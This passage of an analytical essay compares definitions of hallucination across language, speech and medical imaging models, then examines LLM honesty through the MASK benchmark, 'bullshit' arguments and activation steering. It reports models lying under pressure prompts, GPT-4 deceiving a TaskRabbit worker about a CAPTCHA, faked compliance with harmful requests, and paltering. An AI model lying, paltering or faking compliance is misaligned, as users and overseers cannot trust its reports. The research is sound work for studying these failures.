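| Case | Liu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | *Hallucinations in medical devices* | Xia and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
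| 1. Words transcribed from silence | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| 2. True fact that the article lacks | no, unless the article counts as complete | yes | depends on the reference | – | – |
| 3. False date from memory | yes | yes | yes | – | – |
| 4. Short story | no | yes | no | – | – |
| 5. Extra bowel loop | yes | yes | yes, impactful | yes | yes, Type II |
| 6. Vanished lesion | yes | yes | yes, impactful | no | yes if healthy tissue replaces it, not necessarily if it only blurs |
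| 7. Invented eyelashes | depends on what the portrait claims | yes | yes, benign | – | yes, Type II |
| 8. Red door | no | yes | no | – | – |
| 9. Six-fingered hand | yes, if normal anatomy is the reference | yes | not for a viewer who notices | – | – |
| 10. Extra word in synthetic speech | yes | yes | yes | – | – |

Only the extra bowel loop counts under all five.

The third column counts every case as a hallucination, including the short story and the red door. The request for "a house" does not support a red door, but it does not support any other color of door or any particular shape of roof either. Read literally, the rule makes every picture drawn from a short prompt a hallucination, and also a correct birthday, since the question does not contain the date. Yang and colleagues designed their work for captions and for pictures, video and sound made from prompts, so it would be unfair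 to blame them for the birthday or the story, but the door falls within their subject.

Their checking procedure does not follow the literal rule. For a generated picture, it splits the prompt into claims and looks for each one in the picture. It would detect a missing house but would not check the colour of the door. Ignoring the door is sensible, but the same check would also pass a synthetic voice that read "take the two tablets with food", because every word of the script is still there. For captions, the procedure works in reverse, checking whether the picture supports each claim in the caption.

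Yang and colleagues report that 39.2% of the caption samples in their benchmark contain a hallucination, against 48.1% of the generated pictures, videos and sounds. If the human labels follow the procedure, as they seem to, the 39.2% is mostly captions that add things, while the 48.1% is mostly outputs that lack something the user requested. The figures therefore do not show that generators invent more than captioners. Under the literal rule, the second figure would be close to 100%.

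Under the FDA definition, which requires a hallucination to be plausible, a six-fingered hand should be an ordinary error, because anyone who counts the fingers knows that the picture is wrong. Yet *Hallucinations in medical devices* lists pictures of an eye with several optic discs as hallucinations, although an eye doctor would presumably spot the extra disc as quickly as anyone spots an extra finger. If such a picture counts as a hallucination because a patient would miss the extra disc, then it is a hallucination for the patient and an ordinary error for the doctor, and a hospital could lower its hallucination rate by hiring better radiologists. A regulator who wants to know how many errors will slip through can accept that result, but comparing two networks requires the same people to judge both.

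### Why the vanished lesion should count

Xia and colleagues justify their narrow definition by pointing to the kind of work they reviewed. Most nuclear medicine applications turn one version of a scan into a better one, and hallucinations in that work typically appear as small added abnormalities, rarely as large inventions such as an extra organ.

The same kind of fault can cause both additions and omissions. A prior that favours healthy tissue erases lesions, and one that favours lesions adds them. Xia and colleagues describe a network that draws lesions in lesion-free livers because lesions were so common in its training data. If a developer responded by adding many healthy scans to that data, the network would draw fewer false lesions but probably erase more real ones. Its hallucination rate would fall under the narrow definition, which counts only additions, although the network might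 be more dangerous than before.

Two of their illustrations, from SPECT scans that show blood flow, may not fit the definition. They are labeled "false negative perfusion". If the label means that the network drew a false patch of low flow, they fit. If it means that the network hid a real defect, they are omissions, which the definition excludes.

A narrow definition could still be reasonable if researchers published the omission rate alongside the hallucination rate. Radiologists already distinguish false alarms from missed findings, and the two require different precautions. But "hallucination" attracts more attention than "general error", and a developer who reports only the hallucination rate can easily lower it by having the system leave more out.

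### What a common definition would help with

Liu and colleagues ask what it means for a technique to "reduce hallucinations by 40%". The table shows why the question is fair. A method that stops a summariser from adding true background facts would score well under Yang and colleagues' definition but might gain nothing under Liu and colleagues'. Neither result would be much evidence about whether the method stops a model from stating false birthdays.

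Several benchmarks leave such choices unstated. Liu and colleagues rate FavaBench, a test of long answers, as fairly well specified because its records show which documents the model retrieved. Some cases in HaluEval, another test, are ambiguous because it is unclear what the model could see and what counts as true. Two benchmarks may therefore give different results for the same model because they use different standards, and nobody can tell unless both standards are written down.

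A stated reference also lets a program check a model's claims against it. In a chess test described by Liu and colleagues, a program stores the position and the moves that led to it, then gives a language model a written description and a question. If the model answers that White can take the black queen in one move when a pawn blocks the way, the program can use the rules of chess to mark the answer false. Testers can also keep the position fixed and change how much of it the model is given. A companion benchmark, HalluWorld, applies the method to chess, simple grid worlds and computer terminals. Checking answers by program avoids the problem that Kim and colleagues had with brain scans, where two experts marking hallucinations barely agreed.

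Speech and imaging researchers already do much the same. Zolkepli built clips that repeat a phrase a known number of times, and Bhadra and colleagues simulated a scanner so that they had the true image. They did this without a common definition, which is some evidence against the claim that the field needs one. A common definition would mainly help readers compare their numbers with results on text.

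### Do the replies to the objections hold up?

Liu and colleagues answer three objections in their paper, and the replies fare differently when one tries them on speech and images.

The most practical objection to a single definition is that summarising, answering questions and operating software each have their own tests and remedies, which improved without any agreement on a definition. Liu and colleagues reply that a common framework helps predict which remedies will transfer. For example, retrieval fetches documents for a model to read, which helps a great deal when the truth is in documents and very little when it depends on the state of a running program.

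This reasoning extends to other media fairly well. A more detailed scan widens the view and could show whether the patient has one loop of bowel or two, whereas a recording of an empty room already contains everything Whisper needs. But the framework doesn't predict which remedy will work when a system already has enough information. DeepSeek-V3 also had everything it needed when it miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, yet spelling out the word helped there, while training on silence helped Whisper. Nothing in the reference, the view or the conflict policy would have led anyone to expect that difference. Choosing a remedy requires knowing why a system went wrong, which the definition deliberately leaves open.

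Other researchers see hallucination mainly as a failure of calibration, in which a model answers when it should admit that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing fits this view. In *Position*, a paper on trust and models' awareness of their own limits, Geva Pipek (2026) argues that most recent gains on factual questions came from models knowing more facts, not from models getting better at telling what they know from what they don't.

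In reply, Liu and colleagues imagine an agent that has not noticed the Submit button on a web page it is using. If the agent is well calibrated, it may report that it is unsure how to continue. It makes no false claim, but it still fails the task. This is a good argument against treating calibration as a cure for every failure. But it doesn't show that calibration is the wrong way to think about hallucination, because by their own definition the agent avoids hallucinating by admitting its uncertainty.

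Hedged answers are also difficult for Liu and colleagues. Their framework excludes "It is probably 3 July" but includes "3 July, with 70% probability", because they regard the latter as a statement that could turn out false. However, a single birthday cannot show that a 70% estimate was wrong. That requires a test of calibration, which checks whether about 70% of many such estimates were right. They accept that hedged and probabilistic claims may need separate rules.

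The third objection they answer is that hallucination is a problem of access to facts, which better retrieval or memory could solve. Their reply is convincing. A model can misread a document it has retrieved or rely on its own memory instead, and retrieval does not help with a question that requires reasoning, such as whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. Whisper in the empty room is a simpler example of the same point.

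### What does a picture claim?

The most serious objection to a common definition is that all the definitions based on claims assume someone can list those claims. Liu and colleagues admit that how to list them is a choice for whoever designs the test, and add that any evaluation of free-form output has the same problem.

That is true of text, where the difficulty is manageable. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 list the claims in 300 samples and compared its lists with people's. Its lists covered 96% of the human claims for image tasks, 92% for video and 89% for sound. But GPT-4.1 was always listing claims from text, either a caption or a prompt, and never from a picture or a recording. Yang and colleagues note that their approach excludes tasks without text, such as turning an image into sound, and that these may need another way of listing claims. Enlarging a CT scan is also a task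 without text.

The family portrait shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a claim in an image. The grandmother had eyelashes, but probably not at the exact pixels where the portrait shows them. If every pixel counts as a claim, nearly every restored photograph contains a hallucination, including the one of the grey shoe, which has no invented colour. If only objects with names count, an image that puts a tumour's edge two millimetres out of place would not count as a hallucination, although a surgeon may rely on that edge.

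A radiologist could list the claims that matter for a diagnosis, such as the number of loops and whether there is a lesion. The list would be useful but specific to radiology, and the police would need a different one for faces. Speech has a milder form of the problem. Anyone can compare the words of a synthetic voice with the script, but it is less clear whether reading out a diagnosis in an amused tone adds a claim.

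Specialists would therefore still have to do most of the defining. The framework of Liu and colleagues is an outline, and each field has to decide what counts as a claim in its outputs, how precise those claims are, and whose authority they rest on.

### Two problems inside the framework

The definition that Liu and colleagues present as absorbing the earlier ones does not quite cover the one that summarisation researchers used. Maynez and colleagues counted "2016" as a hallucination because the article about Zac Goldsmith did not mention the year. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, if the article is the reference, the year is unknown, and unknown claims do not count as hallucinations.

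Treating the article as complete, so that anything missing from it counts as false, restores the older verdict. Liu and colleagues do describe the article in their summarisation example as complete and authoritative. But the true statement that the election took place in 2016 would then count as false. "False" would mean "not in the article", and for summaries the definition would amount to the rule that Yang and colleagues use.

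The other problem is that Liu and colleagues are inconsistent about whether hallucination depends on what the model knew. They want to reserve the word for errors that arise from a wrong picture of the world. This excludes planning errors, where a system understands the situation but chooses badly, and what they call incentive errors, where a model may know that it is uncertain but has learned to answer confidently anyway. Yet under their formal definition, any false claim counts as a hallucination. They also write that a model with an excellent internal picture of the world could still hallucinate by making overconfident statements when it sees only part of the situation, which fits the formal definition but not the exclusion of incentive errors.

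The choice makes a large difference for errors like the false birthday. If Kalai and colleagues are right that models guess because tests reward guessing, many of the best-known hallucinations are incentive errors, and the exception would exclude them. If the two-answer check in their SimpleQA test roughly identifies the questions on which a model was uncertain, Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination rate on that test is 28% by the formal definition and perhaps 9% with the exception.

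The formal version is the one people can use, because a reader can check a date against a birth certificate but cannot inspect what the model knew when it answered. However, the formal version makes the paper's slogan about inaccurate world modelling misleading, because its test never examines the system's internal model. Most researchers use "world model" for something inside a system. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, describe world models as internal simulators that learn how an environment works, and call them one of the most debated concepts in AI. A reference world model, by contrast, can be a newspaper article. Calling it "the reference" would keep the meaning and avoid that debate.

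### Defining hallucination by its cause

One could instead define hallucination as prior-dominated content, meaning any part of an output that the learned prior determined because the evidence was weak or absent. Liu and colleagues credit Fang and colleagues (2024) with a definition for language models based on mechanisms, and consider that approach valuable for finding out why errors occur. A definition by cause has two advantages. It puts the extra loop and the vanished lesion in the same category, and nobody has to decide how plausible an error is or to whom.

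This definition also counts correct guesses as hallucinations. If a system writes "Wilson" for all thousand noisy recordings in the surname example, all thousand outputs count, although only 50 of the names are wrong. The red door and the short story would count too, because the prompt specifies so little of either.

That result could suit a radiologist, who might want to know that the scanner did not measure a patch of tissue even if the network happened to draw it correctly. But in ordinary use "hallucination" implies an error, and a patient whose scan is right in every detail would be surprised to hear that it contains hallucinations.

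The definition also leaves out errors that almost everyone would call hallucinations. It excludes errors in which a model overrides the evidence, such as counting two ears on a four-eared rabbit, so it probably also excludes the words Whisper transcribes from a recording of an empty room. It also excludes a bright spot that an unstable network draws because of noise in its measurement.

The definition fails in a different way when the prior itself is flawed. It excludes popular misconceptions, which come from plentiful false text rather than a gap. It covers a six-fingered hand because the prompt left the number of fingers open, but for the same reason it covers every five-fingered hand drawn from that prompt. It cannot distinguish the faulty hand from the others because it depends on how much of the picture the prior settled, and the fault lies in what the prior contains.

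Requiring the content to be false excludes lucky guesses. Xia and colleagues describe two definitions that work roughly this way. One, from the tomography research of Bhadra and colleagues, covers structures that are absent from the body and that no method could stably reconstruct from the measurements. The other, which its proponents call confabulation, covers claims that are incorrect and arbitrary, meaning that they change with something irrelevant, such as the random seed. The second definition covers DeepSeek's three different birthdays, but not the popular misconception or a network that erases the same lesion every time. The first excludes a network that contradicts something the scanner recorded, because it requires that the measurements leave the structure open.

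Jin and colleagues do not settle whether a detail's cause or its falsity makes it a hallucination. They describe Type II hallucinations in one place as plausible details that the measurement does not support, and in another as plausible details that are inconsistent with the original. A correctly guessed second loop of bowel is a hallucination by the first description but not the second. In their experiments, people compared the restored pictures with the originals, so a lucky guess would not have counted as a hallucination.

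A definition by cause also poses a practical problem, because applying it requires measuring how much the prior contributed. Sampson and Melchior could do this for galaxies, but a language model that answers from memory has no such separation between prior and evidence. The definition would therefore be hardest to apply to chatbots, where most people encounter the word "hallucination".

Cause works better as a second label beside falsity. The doubled loop of bowel is false because of a gap in the measurement, so the remedy is a better scan. The words Whisper produced for the recording of the empty room are also false, but the evidence was in the recording, so the remedy is to train Whisper differently. If the network had guessed a second loop correctly, that loop would get the label for the gap but not the label for falsity.

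## What follows for the honesty of language models?

Honesty is agreement between what a speaker asserts and what the speaker believes, so knowing that an output is false, or how the error arose, is not enough to judge it. The network that drew a second loop of bowel had no beliefs about the patient, so its error could not be dishonest. Chatbots are a harder case. According to OpenAI's 2023 documentation, GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired while trying to get a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job website, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs out of websites. Unlike the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Tauman Kalai, which helped nobody, this falsehood helped the model complete a task.

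Nobody can tell from a false statement alone whether the speaker is mistaken, dishonest or careless. A mistaken speaker believes the statement, a dishonest one believes something else, and a careless one has not worked out whether it is true.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Many tests that developers present as honesty tests measure whether a model's answers are correct, so a model that learns more facts appears to have become more honest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a known fact, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%.

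The method starts with a "pressure prompt", which gives the model a reason to state something false, for example in a press statement. The model is then asked about the same fact three times in neutral terms, plus two indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A second language model records which answer each response commits to, and a program compares the recorded answers. The table applies the method to invented answers about the poverty rate.

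| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Honesty | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% each time | 11.4% | honest | accurate |
| 11.4% each time | 6% | lie | accurate |
| 9% each time | 9% | honest | inaccurate |
| 9% each time | 11.4% | lie | inaccurate |
| 8%, 14%, 10% | 6% | not a lie | none |

A model can therefore lie even when its statement is true, if it believes something else. DeepSeek-V3's birthday answers resemble the last row. It gave a different date each time, so by this method it had no belief about the birthday and could not lie about it.

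Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, DeepSeek-V3 in 53.5%, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, the automated verdicts matched theirs 86.4% of the time, so small differences between models meant little even then.

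The study also compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The lower honesty scores may partly reflect the scoring method. The honesty score is the share of all examples in which the model did not lie, and a model cannot lie about a fact if it has no consistent belief about it. Suppose two models each lie half the time when they have a belief. If one has beliefs about 60% of the facts and the other about 90%, they lie in 30% and 45% of the examples, so the less knowledgeable model gets the higher honesty score.

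Lying usually also requires an intention to mislead. Ren and colleagues did not check for this intention, and instead wrote situations in which someone could plausibly use the response to deceive. In some of these, the model misleads its own user. In others, the user asks for misleading material to give to someone else, as a company might ask a speechwriter for a false statement. A speechwriter who agrees helps deceive the public but does not lie to the company. Both are bad, but only misleading the user shows that users cannot trust what a model tells them.

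The benchmark also leaves out deception by omission, so it would miss an answer like Bert's "I have to work late", which is true but meant to mislead. It may not capture other kinds of dishonesty either. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) measured how often models fake compliance with harmful requests and found no significant correlation with lying on MASK (r = −0.27, p = 0.49). It concludes that the two are distinct traits, but those figures imply that it compared only about nine models. With nine models, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 in either direction to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

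### Are chatbots indifferent to the truth?

In *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*, Slater restates an argument he made with Hicks and Humphries that chatbots produce bullshit in Harry Frankfurt's sense, because they generate text without regard for whether it is true. If a chatbot has no intentions, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce text that reads like a person's. Either way, they argue, it is not trying to convey facts, even when its answers are right.

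Hicks, Humphries and Slater distinguish two kinds of bullshit. A speaker produces soft bullshit by speaking without concern for the truth, and hard bullshit by also trying to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. Hicks and his colleagues are confident that chatbots produce soft bullshit. They argue more tentatively that chatbots also produce hard bullshit, on the grounds that a chatbot's function is to seem like an ordinary conversational partner, and a function may be enough like an intention.

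They also object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that something unusual has gone wrong, when the same process produces a chatbot's true and false statements. The account based on a learned prior supports this objection. But their argument from design leads to a different conclusion about Whisper. Whisper invents text through much the same kind of word prediction as a chatbot, but its developers built it to write down what people said and judged it by how well it did so. The three kinds of system are therefore not all indifferent to the truth, in the sense of being designed without truth as an aim.

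Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that the comparison with bullshit is broadly right but thinks Frankfurt's definition fits chatbots badly. Indifference to the truth may be a state of mind, which a mindless machine would lack. A machine without intentions may also not be a speaker. Stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" have not greeted anyone, sincerely or insincerely.

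Fisher therefore proposes a definition that mentions no state of mind. A system bullshits if it answers a request for facts with content it has not first assessed for truth. Such a system resembles the careless speaker. The definition excludes fiction, because someone who asks for a story is not asking for facts. Bullshitting is also avoidable under this definition, since developers can add a step that checks the content.

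Fisher's example is a question about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond. In October 2023, ChatGPT described the fall in detail, including the photographers who captured it. In November, it answered the same prompt by saying there was no record of it. Fisher took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. Two responses are little evidence of that, because chatbot output is partly random and the October version might sometimes have given the November answer too. However, the definition does not depend on the example.

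Routledge (2025) argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that the case made by Hicks and colleagues has implausible implications and that its broader aims are incoherent. A separate, practical objection is that the language of bullshit is counterproductive in education, where it conflicts with the current consensus on good teaching practice.

*Chatbot apologies* (2025) accepts that chatbots cannot make genuine assertions, but argues that not everything they produce is bullshit. Nobody expects an apology to track the truth as an assertion should, so the fault in an insincere apology is something other than indifference to truth. If chatbots cannot assert anything, they also cannot be honest or dishonest in the sense used here. Their output could still mislead people, and whoever presents it as reliable would be responsible, as a hospital is when it files a faulty scan.

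### Does training make models indifferent?

Other researchers look for indifference to truth in training, where it would be easier to test. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the ratings reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, and describes the result as "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". In other words, a true answer would score no higher than an equally pleasing false one.

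That is too strong as a general claim. People who rate responses can recognise some falsehoods, and developers can reward answers they have checked. Slater himself writes that reducing false statements has been a high priority for big technology companies. Kalai and colleagues describe a different incentive, created by grading in which a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses none. A quiz contestant under those rules can care about the truth and still guess when they don't know the answer.

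The evidence that this kind of training encourages indifference to truth is more specific. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces an index of this indifference and finds that reinforcement learning from human feedback is associated with higher scores. Models paltered more, meaning they misled with true statements, and their paltering became more harmful. A test of factual accuracy would miss paltering because the statements are true, and MASK would miss it because the statements need not contradict the model's beliefs.

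Ren and colleagues' results also complicate the idea that models are indifferent to the truth. The most capable models answered over 70% of the neutral questions accurately, so their training had made their answers depend on the facts. Hicks and colleagues can reply that good bullshit often contains truth, because truth is convincing. But the same models often changed their answers when a situation rewarded doing so. For a user, knowing when a model's statements stop depending on what it has learned matters more than knowing whether it cares about the truth.

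### What the comparison with speech and images implies

If language models invent facts in roughly the way that Whisper invents phrases and restoration networks invent tissue, an invented answer is not by itself evidence that a model intends to deceive. Nobody attributes such an intention to Whisper or the restoration networks. Showing deception requires other evidence, for example that the model gives a different answer when nothing is at stake, that the falsehood helped it achieve a goal, or that its answer changes with the audience.

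The comparison also suggests that an honest system should indicate how much of its output rests on evidence, which a confidence level does not do. In the surname example, a system that receives only noise can report "Wilson" with 95% confidence and be perfectly calibrated, yet a listener would assume that the audio sounded something like "Wilson". It would be more honest to report that the name was inaudible and that Wilson is the more common of the two possibilities. Similarly, a chatbot that gives a footballer's likely birthplace could explain that it inferred this from the league he plays in.

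MASK would not penalise a chatbot for leaving out that explanation. If the model gave the same country every time, MASK would count the answer as its belief, although it came entirely from the prior, and would count repeating it under pressure as honest. That is a reasonable way to judge lying, since people also form beliefs from what is usual. But someone asked where a player was born would still be expected to mention if they had never heard of him.

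Signalling a lack of evidence also requires some way to abstain. Chatbots can decline in words, and Soi and colleagues' test of audio models gives credit for this. If a clip contains only a piano and the model is asked which violin technique the player is using, "I cannot identify a violin technique from this clip" counts as a supported answer. The test also counts a response as hallucinated if the main answer is right but an added detail has no support. Earlier multiple-choice tests could not credit a model for declining in words or detect unsupported details added to a correct answer.

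Whisper has the no-speech marker but often doesn't output it, and the way developers build new recognisers can hide the problem. Many train a smaller model on Whisper's transcripts after filtering out those that look invented. Zolkepli objects that this removes the examples that could have trained the new model to output nothing when there is no speech. Cutting recordings down to the parts with speech has a similar effect. Zolkepli searched several collections for long runs of repeated text and for words where a detector found no voice. In GigaSpeech, a collection of podcasts and YouTube audio cut to speech, 0.41% of clips had such failures. In AudioSet, which comes from YouTube but is uncut and noisier, 54.70% did. Some developers supply the missing examples by including non-speech audio in the training data, as NVIDIA did for its recogniser Canary-1B-v2.

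Most image generators have no way to abstain comparable to a speech recognizer's empty transcript, and a user could not tell from a blank picture why it was blank. Adding a language model can give an image system a way to abstain, because a chatbot that uses an image generator can decline in words or explain which parts of the picture are guesses.

### Where the comparison misleads

Language models differ from the other systems in ways that matter for honesty. They make claims in sentences, which can include qualifications such as "I'm not sure". They may also represent their own uncertainty, and their training rewards some answers over others. Together, these features allow a model to make a claim that conflicts with information it holds.

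Some evidence that this happens comes from Ren and colleagues, who report that models acknowledged having lied when questioned afterwards, and take this as confirmation that their test measures lying. The acknowledgement shows that a model can recognise the statement as false afterwards, but not that anything in the model registered the falsehood during writing, because the model may have first compared the statement with what it knows when it was questioned.

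The internal features for familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku also suggest that models distinguish some of what they know from what they don't. Researchers can alter a model's internal activity during a conversation, a technique called activation steering. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) derived directions associated with honesty from its own scenarios and tested them on MASK. Llama-3.3-70B gave honest answers 53.6% of the time without steering and between 75.5% and 81.2% of the time with three versions of the method.

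No new facts entered the model, so it must already have had the information needed for many of the honest answers. This is consistent with a model that states falsehoods contradicting what it represents as true, but also with one that became less likely to follow the pressure prompt and has no internal signal that distinguishes true statements from false ones. The improvement was largest for known facts and for facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for statistics. A model can return to a well-known fact more easily than to a figure it never learned, but the directions may also have transferred less well to prompts about statistics.

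MASK also tests whether a model defends a falsehood it produced earlier, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists as "doubling down". This could turn a careless statement into a dishonest one. For example, a model might invent a date, give the right one when asked neutrally, and still insist on the invented one in the original conversation. But the earlier text may itself cause this. People seldom contradict what they have just written, so a model that continues text plausibly has some reason to stay consistent with its mistake, much as Whisper kept to recipes once a speaker had mentioned butter. If the model defends the falsehood only when it is in view, that would support this explanation. Defending it in a new conversation as well, where repeating it brings some benefit, would be better evidence of dishonesty.

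Researchers disagree on whether false statements made from ignorance count as dishonesty. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) measures whether models admit that a question is unanswerable, and treats failure to do so as a sign of dishonesty that complements MASK. By Ren and colleagues' definition, such a failure is not a lie, because the model has no belief to contradict.

Both positions have some merit. The prompt asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date, so giving one implied that it knew. Its three different answers suggest that it did not. If the model had a usable internal signal of its own ignorance, the implied claim was dishonest, even though the date was only a guess; otherwise, the model was mistaken about its own knowledge. The birthday example alone cannot settle this, but a test could look for such a signal inside the model and then check whether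 the model guesses despite the signal more often when wrong answers are not penalized.

### Claims an assistant makes about its own media

Many assistants now transcribe recordings, restore photographs and draw pictures, and introduce the results in sentences. When an assistant writes "Here is the transcript", it claims that the words below occur in the recording. The standard of honesty applies to that sentence, even if the component that produced the transcript cannot be honest or dishonest.

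Suppose an assistant uses Whisper to transcribe a recording, and Whisper invents a line during a pause. If the assistant repeats the line, its statement is false, but it is not lying, because it has no other information about the recording. Whisper also computed the probability that the pause contained no speech. If the software between them discards that number, the user receives the line without a warning, even though part of the system had evidence that the line might be wrong. No component contradicted a belief, so a test of the language model alone would find no dishonesty. The software should pass the number on so that the assistant can write that the line at two minutes may not be speech.

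An assistant describing a generated picture can make all three kinds of false statement. Suppose a user asks for a clock at half past three, the generator draws ten past ten, and the assistant writes "Here is your clock at half past three". The sentence is careless if the assistant never looked at the picture. It is mistaken if the assistant looked but misread the hands, as vision-language models miscounted the rabbit's ears. It is dishonest if the assistant gives the right time when asked neutrally what the clock shows, but still calls the picture correct because the user wanted it to be.

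Unlike the developer of an enlarging program, an assistant that restores a photograph often knows what the user will do with the result, because the user has just explained it. "Here is your photograph, restored" is a fair description for a family that wants to frame a portrait. If the user has written that the police need to identify the man in the picture, the same sentence leaves out that the eyebrows are a guess, and the assistant knows enough to mention it.

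Assistants that hear recordings directly can also make claims that no recording could support. Soi and colleagues include questions about who recorded a clip of breaking glass and with which microphone. An assistant could give a plausible name and model number, but even a correct guess would misrepresent what it had learned from the sound.

### How developers report honesty

Developers have not always distinguished false statements from dishonest ones in their reports. According to Ren and colleagues, Anthropic's honesty evaluations in 2023 tested whether a model was "providing accurate and factual information". A model can improve on such a test by learning more, so its score can be a misleading measure of honesty. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, larger models at first did worse because they repeated the misconceptions more often, and still larger ones later did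 better. Neither change was necessarily due to a change in honesty.

Some reports now measure honesty separately. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a single model, runs MASK's 1,000 public scenarios and gives two scores. The first is the share of responses that are honest. The second counts only the cases in which the evaluators could identify what the model knew, so that a model doesn't score higher because it knows little.

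These scores are not interchangeable with the one Ren and colleagues used. Suppose a model gives 400 honest responses, 300 lies and 200 evasions, and has no consistent belief in the remaining 100 cases. It would score 70% on their main measure, the share of scenarios in which the model does not lie. Its share of honest responses is 40%, or 44% excluding the cases without a belief. A model that refused to respond to any of the pressure prompts would score 100% for avoiding lies and 0% for honest responses. Zolkepli's benchmark has the same problem with a speech recogniser that never writes anything, which makes no errors on silence but is useless for speech. A reader comparing two developers' figures therefore needs the share of evasions as well as the share of lies.

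MASK consists of written prompts about facts, so a good score is weak evidence that an assistant will describe a recording or a picture honestly. Soi and colleagues' benchmark does cover recordings, but it checks whether the evidence supports a claim, not whether the model believed something else. To combine the two methods, a tester could ask a model neutrally, several times, whether anyone speaks in a clip, then ask for a quotation from it on behalf of a journalist with a deadline. If the model consistently answered that nobody speaks and then supplied a quotation, it would be contradicting its earlier answers.
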